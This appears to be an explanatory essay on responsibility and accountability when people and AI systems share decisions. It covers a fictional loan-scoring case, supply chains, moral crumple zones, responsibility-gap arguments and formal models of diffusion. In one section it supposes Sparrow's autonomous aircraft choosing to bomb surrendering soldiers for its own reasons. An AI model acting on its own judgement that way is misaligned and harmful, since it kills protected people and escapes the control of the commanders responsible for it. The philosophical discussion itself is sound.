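# Accountability shared between people and AI systems, and the failure to foresee public harm

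## What it means to share responsibility with a machine

Many organisations now make decisions about people with the help of an AI system. A person may accept or reject the system's recommendation, or may only supervise while the system acts. When such a decision does harm, it can be hard to settle who must answer for it. Philosophers, lawyers, engineers and social scientists have studied this problem and the closely related question of why the people who build and use AI so often fail to foresee the harm.

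Suppose a bank buys an AI model from a software vendor to score loan applications. A loan officer sees the score and a recommendation, has about six minutes for each file, and nearly always confirms the recommendation. The vendor trained the model on borrowers with long credit histories. When an applicant has no credit history in the country, the bank's computer system fills the empty field with a zero, which the model scores like a record of unpaid debt. Over several months the bank refuses a few hundred recent immigrants who would have repaid. When one of them complains, the loan officer, the vendor and the bank's compliance unit each give a truthful answer. The officer cites the score. The vendor cites the contract, which makes the bank responsible for every final decision and for its own data. The compliance unit cites the procedure it approved, under which a person signs each refusal.

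The case is invented, but the setting is realistic. When Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), it wrote that firms and consumers would probably hand more financial decisions to AI.

### Four senses of responsibility

Calling the officer, the vendor or the bank "responsible" can mean several things. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) distinguish four of these meanings in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, building on the work of the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

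Causal responsibility is the most general kind. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. At the bank, the set might contain the zero in the empty field, the way the model scores zeros, the officer's confirmations, and the fact that nobody compared refusal rates between groups of applicants. Together these produce months of wrongful refusals, but if any one were missing, the rest would not. So all of them are causes, and the test does not rank them.

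Role responsibility is the set of tasks and moral or legal duties that come with a position, which is what people usually mean by someone's "responsibilities". Porter and colleagues propose that a role should be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. The officer's role seems unlikely to meet the last two conditions. If the bank expects her to review eighty files a day, which leaves six minutes for each, she cannot both meet the target and examine every refusal.

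Legal liability is the duty to pay for or otherwise repair a harm, and in criminal law it extends to punishment. To win a negligence claim in a common-law country, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Contract law gives the refused applicants little recourse against the vendor, since contractual duties are mostly owed between the parties who signed. The bank may be liable for wrongs that the officer committed as its employee, which is called vicarious liability. *What's my role?* (2024), a study of responsibility for safety-critical AI, cites this as a case in which a party is liable for a harm without having helped cause it.

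Porter and colleagues describe moral responsibility in two stages. An outcome is attributable to an actor who helped to cause it, could have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen it. It is then fair to ask that actor for reasons. Blame also requires that the actor failed to meet a moral duty or the ordinary standard of care for other people.

Causing harm is only the first condition of blame, though people easily confuse the two. NHS England advises investigators of patient-safety incidents not to use the word "cause", because readers associate it with blame and liability. Porter and colleagues worry that this caution can get in the way of learning from the incident.

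The AI model fits only part of this scheme. It can cause a result, and engineers can give it a task. Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot have duties, owe damages or deserve blame, because no legal system recognises AI systems as legal persons and an AI system cannot choose not to act as it does. Other philosophers reach the same conclusion on the grounds that AI systems lack consciousness or understanding. When a person and a machine share a decision, they therefore share the tasks and both help cause the result, but duties, liability and blame remain with people and organisations, even where those people did little of the deciding.

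Accountability is different from all four. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a regulator. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. (Porter and colleagues also use "moral accountability" to mean deserving blame.) The bank may have to account for its refusals to a regulator before anyone has worked out who was at fault. If the regulator's powers cover only banks, the vendor may be badly at fault and have no forum to face. Publishing a description of its model would not be enough to make the vendor accountable, because Bovens regards transparency as a precondition of accountability, which also requires a specific forum to examine the information.

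*A relationship and not a thing* (2022) criticises this picture for leaving out the applicants. If only the regulator and the developer take part, the people whom a system affects cannot press their own interests or challenge the regulator's work. The paper proposes a three-way relationship in which the public can make demands of both the regulator and the developer, including through litigation.

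### Control, knowledge and foresight

Philosophers usually hold that a person can be blamed for an action only if they had enough control over it and were sufficiently aware of what they were doing and what might follow. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls these the control condition and the epistemic condition.

Porter and colleagues use a fictitious collision at sea to show how control affects moral responsibility. An operator on shore steering a crewless ship sees that it will hit another vessel, but loses the connection before she can change its course. The ship switches to autonomous mode. Salt and rain have degraded its camera images, the collision-avoidance system fails to classify the other vessel in time, and several of that vessel's crew die. The operator could not have sent the command to change course, so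 she is not morally responsible for that omission. If she could still have warned the other crew and did not, she may well be morally responsible for failing to do so.

The encyclopedia's example for knowledge is a man who presses a wall button and starts a treadmill that a woman is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. If he thought the button was a light switch, his ignorance seems to excuse him, unless the ignorance was his own fault, perhaps because he had not read the warning sign above the button. Most philosophers accept that culpable ignorance does not fully excuse a person.

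The vendor is in much the same position as the man at the wall. It did not know that its model would refuse people because a field was empty, and whether that excuses it depends on whether it should have tested the model on people without a credit history. This is a question of foreseeability, which is whether a reasonable person in the same position could have expected this kind of harm. Philosophers disagree about how specific the expectation has to be. Some require that the person had in mind the exact kind of event that occurred. Others require only a belief that someone might come to harm, and on their view a vendor that expected "some wrong scores" has foreseen enough.

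A harder question is whether people are to blame for harm they never considered. The philosopher Zimmerman argued in 1997 that ignorance is blameworthy only if it stems from an earlier failure to find out, and that this failure is blameworthy only if the person was aware of doing wrong at the time, or was to blame for not being aware, and so on backwards. Few such chains lead back to someone who knowingly did wrong, so a vendor that never considered recent immigrants would often escape blame. Critics reply that people could then avoid blame by deliberately not thinking about possible harm. Many of them hold that people can be blamed if they were able to become aware. This position seems more workable for companies, whose ignorance often comes from decisions about what to test.

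Shared decisions weaken both control and foresight. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI agents, systems that carry out many steps towards a goal without approval of each step. The user sets the goal and the system selects the means, so the user gives up some control and, because the means can be unexpected, some foresight. Reed and colleagues also draw on Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor's argument that accountability is coherent only where the same party has knowledge and control at the same time. At the bank, knowledge and control are split between the vendor, which is best placed to find the model's weak spots, and the officer, who signs the refusals. Whether it is fair to blame either of them depends on what each could have foreseen.

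### The chain from developer to public

Helen Nissenbaum pointed out in 1996 that groups usually build computer systems, which makes it difficult to find an individual who is responsible for the outcome. She called this the problem of many hands. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that the problem now involves many organisations as well as many people. A company can sell a product built on a model it rents from a cloud provider, which continues to run and control the model. Universities, for instance, have bought exam-proctoring software that repackages Amazon's facial recognition.

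In such a chain the developer builds the system, the deployer puts it to use, and the operator works with it or supervises it at the moment of decision. The affected public lives with the result. (Usage varies: the EU's AI Act would call the bank a deployer, while Reed and colleagues call it a user and keep "deployer" for firms in between that adapt the model.)

| Link | In the loan example | What it can see | What it can change |
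|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The vendor | Training data, test results, known weaknesses; little of how customers use the model | The model, its documentation, the terms of sale |
| Deployer | The bank, with its compliance unit | Applicants' files, refusal rates, complaints; little of how the vendor built the model | Whether to use the model, the data it receives, the officer's instructions and time |
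| Operator | The loan officer | One file, one score, one recommendation | The decision on that file |
| Affected public | The applicants | The refusal, and sometimes a reason | Very little, except by complaint or lawsuit |

Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a firm at the end of the chain may not know about a risk. Its suppliers may know about the risk but not disclose it, most likely for commercial reasons. The suppliers may not know about it either. Or the risk may come from the way the parts interact, and so appear only in use. The zero in the empty field is an example of the third, since a bank engineer could have found it harmless and the vendor never saw it.

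Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for how far along the supply chain each party can see, which may be only one or two steps. The horizon can be closer still with language models. Each organisation can add its own standing instructions, known as a system prompt, and *Position is Power* (2025) reports that each can see only the instructions it added. Even among researchers, the evidence about who supplies whom is relatively underdeveloped, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

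### Diffusion, gap and displacement

Responsibility can go wrong along this chain in three ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Diffusion of responsibility occurs when several parties are responsible for one outcome, so each can blame the others or feels less bound to act. The bank's vendor and compliance unit each assume that the other is checking refusal rates, and neither does. *What's my role?* lists such failures as duties that are unassigned, duplicated or not communicated. Nissenbaum named four barriers to accountability: many hands, software bugs, "blaming the computer", and firms owning software without being liable for it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, re-examined these barriers for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022).

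A responsibility gap is a harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. The loan example would contain one if the vendor had tested thoroughly, the bank had checked its data, the officer had read every file carefully, and the model had still gone wrong in a way none of them could have foreseen. Philosophers dispute whether real cases ever look like this, and Porter and colleagues insist that responsibility must always trace back to people and institutions at some point in the system's life.

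In displacement, the nearest human takes the blame. The bank dismisses the officer for careless work and keeps the model, the data feed and the six minutes. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a person who is blamed when an automated system they had little control over fails. Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know, and the reading they relied on was misleading. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error, although the plant's managers had known for weeks beforehand about the clogging pipe that started it.

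Blame does not always move this way. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, after months of inquiry, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Patients' reports of pain had been the technicians' only sign that anything was wrong.

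The differences between the three matter in practice. A bank that suffers from diffusion of responsibility can write down who checks what. If it instead names one officer as responsible for every refusal, it will always have somebody to blame, but that officer may become a crumple zone.

### Oversight and its limits

The officer's signature is a form of human oversight, in which a person monitors an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. Oversight works only if that person has the time, information and authority to disagree. Elish found that regulators certified an aircraft autopilot as working correctly so long as the pilot had a specified amount of time to take over, and that no certificate covered the interaction between pilot and autopilot. When the handover went badly, as it did on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot still counted as working correctly, so the failure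 could only be attributed to the pilot.

Experimenters have measured automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, in many settings. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people who are meant to judge for themselves will begin to rubber-stamp the machine's recommendations. A high rate of agreement does not prove that this has happened, because an officer who confirms 98 percent of a good model's recommendations may be checking them well. To find out, one has to look at the files where the model was wrong.

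A downstream effect is a consequence that appears after a system's release and often affects people who neither built nor used it. An applicant who is refused a loan may borrow from a more expensive lender and fall behind on rent. If the vendor sells the same model to five other banks, all of them may refuse the applicant, and no single bank would notice. Effects like these are the hardest for anyone in the chain to foresee, and the ones people can most easily treat as someone else's responsibility.

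### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Philosophical argument can establish what a view of blame implies, such as whether it allows for responsibility gaps, but not how often those gaps occur. Porter and colleagues chose every fact in their example of a collision at sea, so it is a good exercise in sorting responsibilities but not evidence of how investigators sort them.

Formal models define responsibility more precisely. For example, a mathematician can define people as responsible for an outcome if they had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did, and then prove which ways of organising a decision leave nobody responsible. The proof is certain, but it takes a separate argument to show that the definition matches what people ordinarily mean by responsibility.

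Controlled experiments are the best way to find out whether one feature changes behaviour or judgement. In a vignette study, participants judge a short written case in which the experimenter varies a single feature at random, such as whether the officer followed or overruled the model. However, the participants' jobs are not at stake, and the written case leaves out the workload of eighty files a day. Surveys and interviews with researchers and developers record what people say they expect or consider their duty, which may differ from what they do under a deadline.

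Investigations and court cases come closest to real events, and investigators can often compel testimony and documents. But they cover only harms that somebody noticed and pursued, and a court answers only the legal question before it, which may leave out most of the chain that led to the harm. Elish studied famous accidents, largely through American news coverage. Her cases show that an operator who had little control can end up with the blame, but not how common that is.

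## Whether anyone is responsible for what a learning machine does

Engineers do not write out in advance everything that a learning machine will do. They build a system that adjusts itself to data or experience, and it may then behave in ways that none of them expected. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines cause. The argument runs as follows:

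1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over what led to it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The makers and operators of learning machines often have too little control and too little knowledge.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines cause.

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but the philosophers who have replied are mainly concerned with moral responsibility.

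### How makers and operators lose control

Matthias starts with ordinary products. A manufacturer tells the operator what a device will do in normal use, usually in a manual, and so hands control to them. A candle needs no manual, because everyone knows what candles do. Someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected that.

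Some accidents already fall outside this scheme. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, and radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, the vehicle may be lost in a hole without anyone being at fault. Society accepts the loss and shares the cost. Matthias claims that learning machines will make such cases much more common, including cases where people feel that somebody ought to answer for the harm.

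The reason is that each advance in programming takes some control away from the programmer. In a conventional program, the programmer writes every line and can find and fix every error. An expert system draws its own conclusions, but from written rules that a person can read and correct. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights. Engineers can test the network on examples, but they cannot tell from the weights what it has learned or, more importantly for Matthias, what it has not learned. Some systems also keep learning by trial and error while people use them. These systems have to make mistakes to improve, and because they keep changing, a test result may no longer describe the machine a week later.

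Matthias imagines a learning elevator that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at great cost to the company. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the elevator's waiting times will eventually approach the best possible average, but could not have predicted this wait. Human supervision is not always a solution. An AI system that diagnoses lung cancer in a region without a pathologist is useful because there is no expert to check it. Nobody can follow sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor tower closely enough to correct them in time.

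The loan model from the earlier example fits only part of this description. It does not learn after delivery, so the vendor could have tested the exact model the bank uses. But if the model is a neural network, reading its weights would not have shown anyone how it treats an empty field.

Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a new way to deal with the harm. In a footnote he concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning elevators without a proper warning, but he treats responsibility for the half-hour wait as a separate question. Much of the later debate is about whether the two questions can be separated.

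### Sparrow's autonomous weapon

Matthias says little about why the machine cannot take the blame. Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that it cannot, using a harder case. A pilotless aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that the aircraft made no targeting error and that its orders were clear. It had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face war crime charges.

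The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. If the weapon also learns from experience and makes its own choices, Sparrow thinks blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer knowingly took a risk by sending the weapon into action. Armies already hold officers responsible when artillery shells land off target, and Sparrow accepts that the same could apply to a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But a shell does not choose its target, and the more a weapon really chooses, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its choice.

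Sparrow holds that an agent can be morally responsible only if punishing it makes sense, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer in a way other people take seriously. The army could destroy the aircraft, but it is hard to imagine the aircraft suffering. If engineers built a machine that could suffer in this way, its destruction would matter as much as the death of a soldier, and the army would lose its main reason for sending machines to war.

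Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. An army could hold officers responsible for whatever their weapons do, but it would then punish some of them for acts they could not control.

Sparrow's argument assumes a highly autonomous weapon, an aircraft that acts on its own aims and beliefs and can revise them. In 2007 he thought that existing weapons were closer to artillery, and that requiring human approval for every use of lethal force would avoid the problem for some time. He also expected armies to drop this requirement once combat became too fast for human decisions. His argument therefore does not show a responsibility gap for every weapon that is hard to predict.

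### Control and the decision to take a risk

Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, argue that a person can be responsible for harm without being in control when it happens. Their example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver, who knew a seizure was possible and decided to drive anyway, is responsible despite having no control of the car during the seizure. Lauwaert and Oimann think the same is true of a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and of someone who uses a self-driving car.

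Matthias could answer that the driver had control when deciding to drive. But whoever decides to sell or use a learning machine also has control when making that decision, so this answer would keep the premise about control but require giving up the claim that makers and operators lack it.

Culpable ignorance does not fully excuse makers and operators. Lauwaert and Oimann argue that users of autonomous systems have a duty to consider what could go wrong, just as drivers have a duty to know that they must stop at a red light.

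The comparison with epilepsy works less well when the risk was worth taking. Suppose a city replaces its bus drivers with an automated system that halves the number of deaths, and the system then kills someone a human driver would have avoided. The city knowingly took the risk, but it seems to have been right to do so. *Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024) reports a similar objection from other philosophers, that refusing to use unpredictable machines means giving up too much as the machines become safer overall. Knowingly taking a risk may therefore be enough to make people answerable for the result, and perhaps liable for it, but they are to blame only if the risk was unreasonable or they did too little to reduce it.

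Sparrow and his critics both appeal to child soldiers but draw opposite conclusions. Sparrow finds an army of children terrifying because nobody is in control, and he thinks nobody is responsible when the children kill civilians. Lauwaert and Oimann expect most people to hold the officer who sent them responsible. The two sides may disagree partly because sending children into battle is already a serious wrong, so the officer is guilty of something whatever the children do. An officer who deploys a well-tested weapon for good reasons has done nothing comparably wrong.

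Vallor and Vierkant have a more general objection. Psychologists have found that people often do not know why they acted as they did, and that hunger, tiredness and irrelevant cues can affect their choices, though researchers still dispute how well some of these findings replicate. A clinician may miss a diagnosis and be unable to say why, even in hindsight, but is still clearly responsible. If imperfect knowledge and control were enough to create a responsibility gap, there would be gaps throughout ordinary life. This is a good argument against demanding full self-knowledge, but it is weaker against Matthias's point about control, because the clinician made the diagnosis personally, while the elevator's manufacturer did not decide where the elevator would wait.

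### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Matthias is right that the makers of a learning machine often cannot predict a particular event, but Lauwaert and Oimann reply that the makers can often predict the kind of event. Everyone who uses a self-driving car should know that it could hit a cyclist, even though nobody knows when or where. Vallor and Vierkant describe such systems as "predictably unpredictable" and trace this reply to the philosophers Johannes Himmelreich and Deborah Johnson.

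One of Matthias's own examples can be used against him. Sony's robot dog AIBO could learn new ways of walking. Matthias imagines an advanced version that learns to gallop because this saves battery power, then runs into a small child and injures him. The manufacturer might not have foreseen the galloping. But a company that sells a moving robot for family homes can expect it to bump into children sometimes, however it walks, and can limit its weight and speed.

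Matthias argues that statistical knowledge does not help to settle who is responsible, because even if 97 percent of elevators perform almost perfectly, a given elevator may still make errors. This standard seems too strict. An officer who orders artillery fire has only statistical knowledge of where the shells will land, and Sparrow agrees that the officer is responsible for the decision to fire.

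How many cases this reply covers depends on how broadly one describes the harm. Makers would be responsible for everything if they only had to expect some wrong scores, but hardly anyone could have foreseen the zero in the empty field. A more useful description is that credit models tend to make more mistakes about kinds of people missing from the training data. This is general enough for a vendor to have known beforehand and specific enough to guide testing.

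Lauwaert and Oimann accept that there may still be a responsibility gap when even the kind of harm was unforeseeable. That is a much smaller set of cases than Matthias had in mind. Its size depends partly on what developers can foresee, which philosophers cannot settle by argument.

### Whether the machine can be responsible

A few philosophers would give machines a share of the responsibility. According to *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022), Christian List has suggested treating some AI systems like group agents, such as companies, and giving them a form of moral and legal responsibility. Dane Leigh Gogoshin has argued that a machine can count as a responsible agent if it reliably behaves according to moral norms, whether or not it has feelings.

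Hyungrae Noh makes a more limited proposal in *Beyond the Responsibility Gap* (2025). Noh accepts that AI systems lack the consciousness and intentions that blame normally requires. Drawing on the philosopher Luciano Floridi, Noh shifts the emphasis from blame to a duty to prevent harm by monitoring, modifying and, if necessary, disconnecting a system. Developers, users and AI systems that are autonomous enough share this duty.

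Vallor and Vierkant reject Gogoshin's view. They regard responsible agency as a skill that people maintain by understanding moral reasons and other people's reactions. Engineers can train a machine to behave better, but Vallor and Vierkant attribute the understanding behind the improvement to the engineers. They add that people can steer an asteroid away from Earth without making the asteroid a responsible agent. A similar objection applies to the part of Noh's proposal that gives duties to machines. An AI system can monitor another system and shut it down, but it is unclear what calling this a duty adds to saying engineers designed it to do so.

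List's comparison has a different weakness. A fine takes money from a company, and the people who run it can respond by changing its policies. An AI system has no money of its own unless the law gives it some, and its developers and deployers are the ones who could change it.

These arguments leave open whether a machine could ever be responsible. Lauwaert and Oimann hold that an agent can be responsible only if praise and punishment can affect it physically or mentally, and they think current systems cannot be affected in this way. But they ask readers to imagine a scientist who replaces a person's neurons one by one with microchips that do the same job. If that person could still feel pain, it would be rash to rule out pain in every machine. Feeling pain would still not be enough to make a machine responsible, since dogs feel pain and nobody holds a dog morally responsible for knocking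 over a vase.

Danaher cites the computer scientist Joanna Bryson among those who fear that autonomous machines will help people avoid their moral and legal responsibilities. This could happen if Sparrow is right that makers become less responsible as their machines become more autonomous, since makers would then have a reason to exaggerate the autonomy. Vallor and Vierkant point out that even the most advanced systems typically need a great deal of human support. People are no longer in the loop for a particular task, but they are still part of the larger system.

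Blaming a machine can still help show where the fault lay. Newspapers that blamed the computer for the Therac-25 radiation overdoses were right that the software was at fault, and this directed suspicion away from the technicians. According to Vallor and Vierkant, Daniel Tigard makes a related proposal in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021), that systems should give people explanations that help them understand why things happen. He accepts that a machine cannot answer as a moral agent. An explanation from the loan model might reveal the zero in the empty field, but someone would still have to ask why nobody at the bank or the vendor had looked for it.

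### No gap, or too many responsible people

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Tigard argues that Matthias's problem does not exist. Danaher summarises part of the argument as a dilemma. If people can trace responsibility for a harm to a human being, there is no gap. If they cannot, and the machine is not a suitable target for blame, there is still no gap, because it was a mistake to demand that someone be responsible.

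The second half of the dilemma is less convincing. Matthias can agree that there is no suitable target, since that is what he means by a gap. He and Tigard disagree about whether anything important is then missing. Tigard argues that people have many ways of holding one another responsible and can adapt them to new situations. They already hold owners to account for unpredictable dogs, and they can demand that the people behind an AI system do better in future. These practices may well be enough to prevent the next injury. They may not satisfy a victim who wants to know who wronged them, although there is no one to name if nobody did.

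Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that there are usually too many responsible people. Kiener is concerned with moral answerability, which means others can reasonably ask a person to explain and justify their conduct. On this account, a person is answerable for a harm, even if they were not at fault, when they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm.

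Kiener's main example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child despite taking every reasonable care. Kiener argues that the driver must not dismiss the death as having nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an explanation if they ask for one, even if all he can say is that he did his best and could not prevent it. Refusing would be disrespectful and would harm them further.

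The same test applies to a crash to which several people contributed. An engineer, Carol, designs a self-driving car to speed up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes misclassifies a short gap in fog as a clear road. The owner, Dan, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly on wet roads. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes, and it would not have crashed without both the software and the tyres. Carol and Dan each owe the victims an answer, and neither is excused by the other's contribution. Kiener would also hold answerable any testers, interface designers, regulators and safety consultants who contributed to the crash. Someone whose backup system was defective would not be answerable if the backup was never used.

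When many people in a long supply chain are responsible, victims cannot get an answer from all of them, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

Kiener's view is compatible with much of what Matthias says, because a person can owe an explanation without deserving blame. Kiener anticipates the objection that this leaves a blame gap and replies that a fair system of answerability would make blame unnecessary unless an inquiry found someone at fault. Here the two disagree, because Matthias thinks that leaving such harms without a responsible party threatens society's moral framework. Kiener's position seems stronger where everyone took proper care, because it gives the victims an explanation without inventing a culprit. But it rests on a form of responsibility that, as Kiener acknowledges, most philosophers do not recognise.

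### Other problems that people call gaps

Some writers use the word "gap" for several problems. Goetze's *Mind the Gap*, for instance, lists both the causal distance between designers and outcomes and the dilution of agency in large teams. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four gaps, in a scheme that Danaher summarises. Matthias was mainly describing a culpability gap.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise with the loan model |
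|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone took proper care and the error was unforeseeable |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own part in a decision | The officer cannot say why she refused the loan beyond citing the score |
| Public accountability | An explanation that officials can give to citizens | A state lender uses the model and cannot explain its refusals to parliament |
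| Active responsibility | People who recognise and carry out their duty to prevent harm | Nobody thinks that comparing refusal rates is their job |

These gaps can occur separately. If the bank's staff neglected a clear duty to compare refusal rates, there would be an active responsibility gap but no culpability gap, because the staff would deserve blame. Better explanations might close the moral accountability gap but still leave nobody to blame.

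In the problem of many hands, several people are responsible for a harm, and it is difficult to work out who is responsible for what, and how much. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem in 1980 in connection with public officials, and Nissenbaum later applied it to computing. Lauwaert and Oimann illustrate it with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design made the disaster worse. Better evidence could help an investigator work out each person's share of responsibility, whereas in a true responsibility gap it would only confirm that nobody was to blame.

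The two are not always easy to tell apart. Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the AI responsibility gap reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether groups can be responsible agents, depending on how one understands the agency of AI. This fits the bank well, since a few hundred wrongful refusals resulted from many small decisions by different people. It does not fit every case, because a programmer could build and use a learning machine alone, and it might still cause a harm that the programmer could not have foreseen.

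Elish's moral crumple zone is about whom people blame, which may have little to do with who deserves it. A crumple zone can form whether or not there is a responsibility gap. Blaming the loan officer protects the vendor and the bank's managers if they were careless, and if nobody was careless, it hides the fact that nobody deserved blame. Sparrow's officer would also take blame that nobody deserved if an army made officers answer for every choice of an autonomous weapon.

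Vallor and Vierkant think the most serious gap is one of vulnerability. They compare a clinician who makes a disastrous diagnosis with an automated system that makes the same mistake while a medical professional checks only samples of its results. The clinician has to face the patient and may lose confidence, reputation and income. In the automated case, no single person is exposed in this way, so the patient's anger may not move anyone to change. This is a problem for Kiener too, because a hundred people could each owe the patient an answer without any of them feeling much pressure to give it.

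Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors had to decide which patients would get a ventilator, and whatever they chose, they failed someone they had a duty to help. Danaher argues that leaving some of these tragic choices to a machine could spare people part of the burden, provided society accepts that nobody is fully responsible for the result. He does not extend the argument to every decision, and it would not apply to the bank, which had no competing duty to refuse applicants who would have repaid their loans.

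## What formal models prove about gaps and diffusion

Some responsibility gaps come from the way an organisation divides up a decision, not from how predictable a machine is, and computer scientists can prove where they occur. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) starts from a principle that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed in 1969: people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Naumov and Tao take "could have done otherwise" to mean that the person had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever everyone else did. They call this counterfactual responsibility.

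### Decisions as trees

Naumov and Tao represent a decision as a tree, which they call a mechanism. At each branching point, or node, one agent chooses which branch to follow, and every path ends in an outcome such as "approve" or "deny". The agents move in turn, each knows all the earlier moves, and chance plays no part. An agent can be a person, an institution or an AI system.

To find out what an agent could have guaranteed, one works backwards from the ends of the tree. Game theorists call this backward induction. Let win(a, S) be the set of points from which agent a can make sure that the outcome belongs to the set S:

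- An ending is in win(a, S) if its outcome is in S.
- A node where a chooses is in win(a, S) if at least one of the next points is.
- A node where someone else chooses is in win(a, S) only if all of the next points are.

Suppose a decision ends in outcome Y, and let Alt be the set of all possible outcomes. Agent a is counterfactually responsible if the path to that ending passes through a point in win(a, Alt∖{Y}), where a could have guaranteed an outcome other than Y. Diffusion occurs if two or more agents are responsible at the same ending, and a gap occurs if no agent is.

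An agent a is a dictator at a node if a can bring about any outcome from there, meaning that the node is in win(a, {Y}) for every outcome Y. A dictator at the start of the tree is a dictator over the whole decision. In an elected dictatorship, every path passes through a node where some agent is a dictator, but different paths can have different dictators.

### A model that approves or flags

Suppose the bank from the earlier example reorganises its lending. The model now either approves an application automatically or flags it, and the loan officer approves or denies each flagged application. An application can therefore end in automatic approval, approval after review, or denial.

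The officer can guarantee either outcome at her node, so the node is in both win(officer, {approve}) and win(officer, {deny}). The model can guarantee neither, because the officer makes the choice.

At the start, where the model chooses, it can guarantee an approval by approving the application automatically. The officer can also guarantee an approval, since she can approve anything the model flags. Neither can guarantee a denial alone, because the officer may approve a flagged application and the model may approve an application without showing it to her.

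| Ending | Could the model have guaranteed the opposite? | Could the officer? | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | No, the officer could have approved a flagged file | No, she never saw the file | Nobody |
| Approval after review | No, the officer had the last word | Yes, by denying | The officer |
| Denial | Yes, by approving automatically | Yes, by approving | Both |

This design therefore has both diffusion and a gap. If the officer wrongly denies a loan, she and the model are both responsible. If the bank automatically lends to someone who cannot repay and later loses their home, neither is responsible, even though the model decided alone.

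### Avoiding diffusion requires a dictator

Naumov and Tao prove two theorems:

- A two-agent mechanism without diffusion must make one of the agents a dictator.
- With more agents, a mechanism without diffusion must be an elected dictatorship.

On each path through the decision tree, the agent who makes the last real choice could have picked a different outcome and so is responsible. If another agent could earlier have steered the decision to a part of the tree where that outcome was impossible, that agent is responsible too. To avoid this diffusion, every agent who makes a last choice must be able to pick any outcome, which makes that agent a dictator at that point. With two agents, the decision can be treated as a contest to become the first dictator. One player always has a winning strategy in such a contest, so that player was in control from the start.

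The bank could avoid diffusion by giving the officer the final say on every application and having the model only make a recommendation. Whatever the model recommends, only the officer can guarantee an approval or a denial. She alone is responsible for every decision, so there is no diffusion and no gap. But a design can pass both tests and still be a moral crumple zone, because the calculation doesn't depend on how much time she has. If the bank cuts her six minutes per file to five seconds, the tree stays the same and all the responsibility still falls on her.

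With a second officer, the bank could have the model send each application to one of the two for a final decision. In this arrangement, called an elected dictatorship, neither officer controls the whole process, but each is a dictator over the files she receives and is solely responsible for them. The model is responsible for nothing, even if it sends the hardest files to the officer with the least time.

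Responsibility can be diffused even when one agent is a dictator. In Naumov and Tao's tree for American law-making, Congress is a dictator because it can reject a bill or pass it over the president's veto. But if the president vetoes a bill and Congress then drops it, both are responsible, since either could have made it law.

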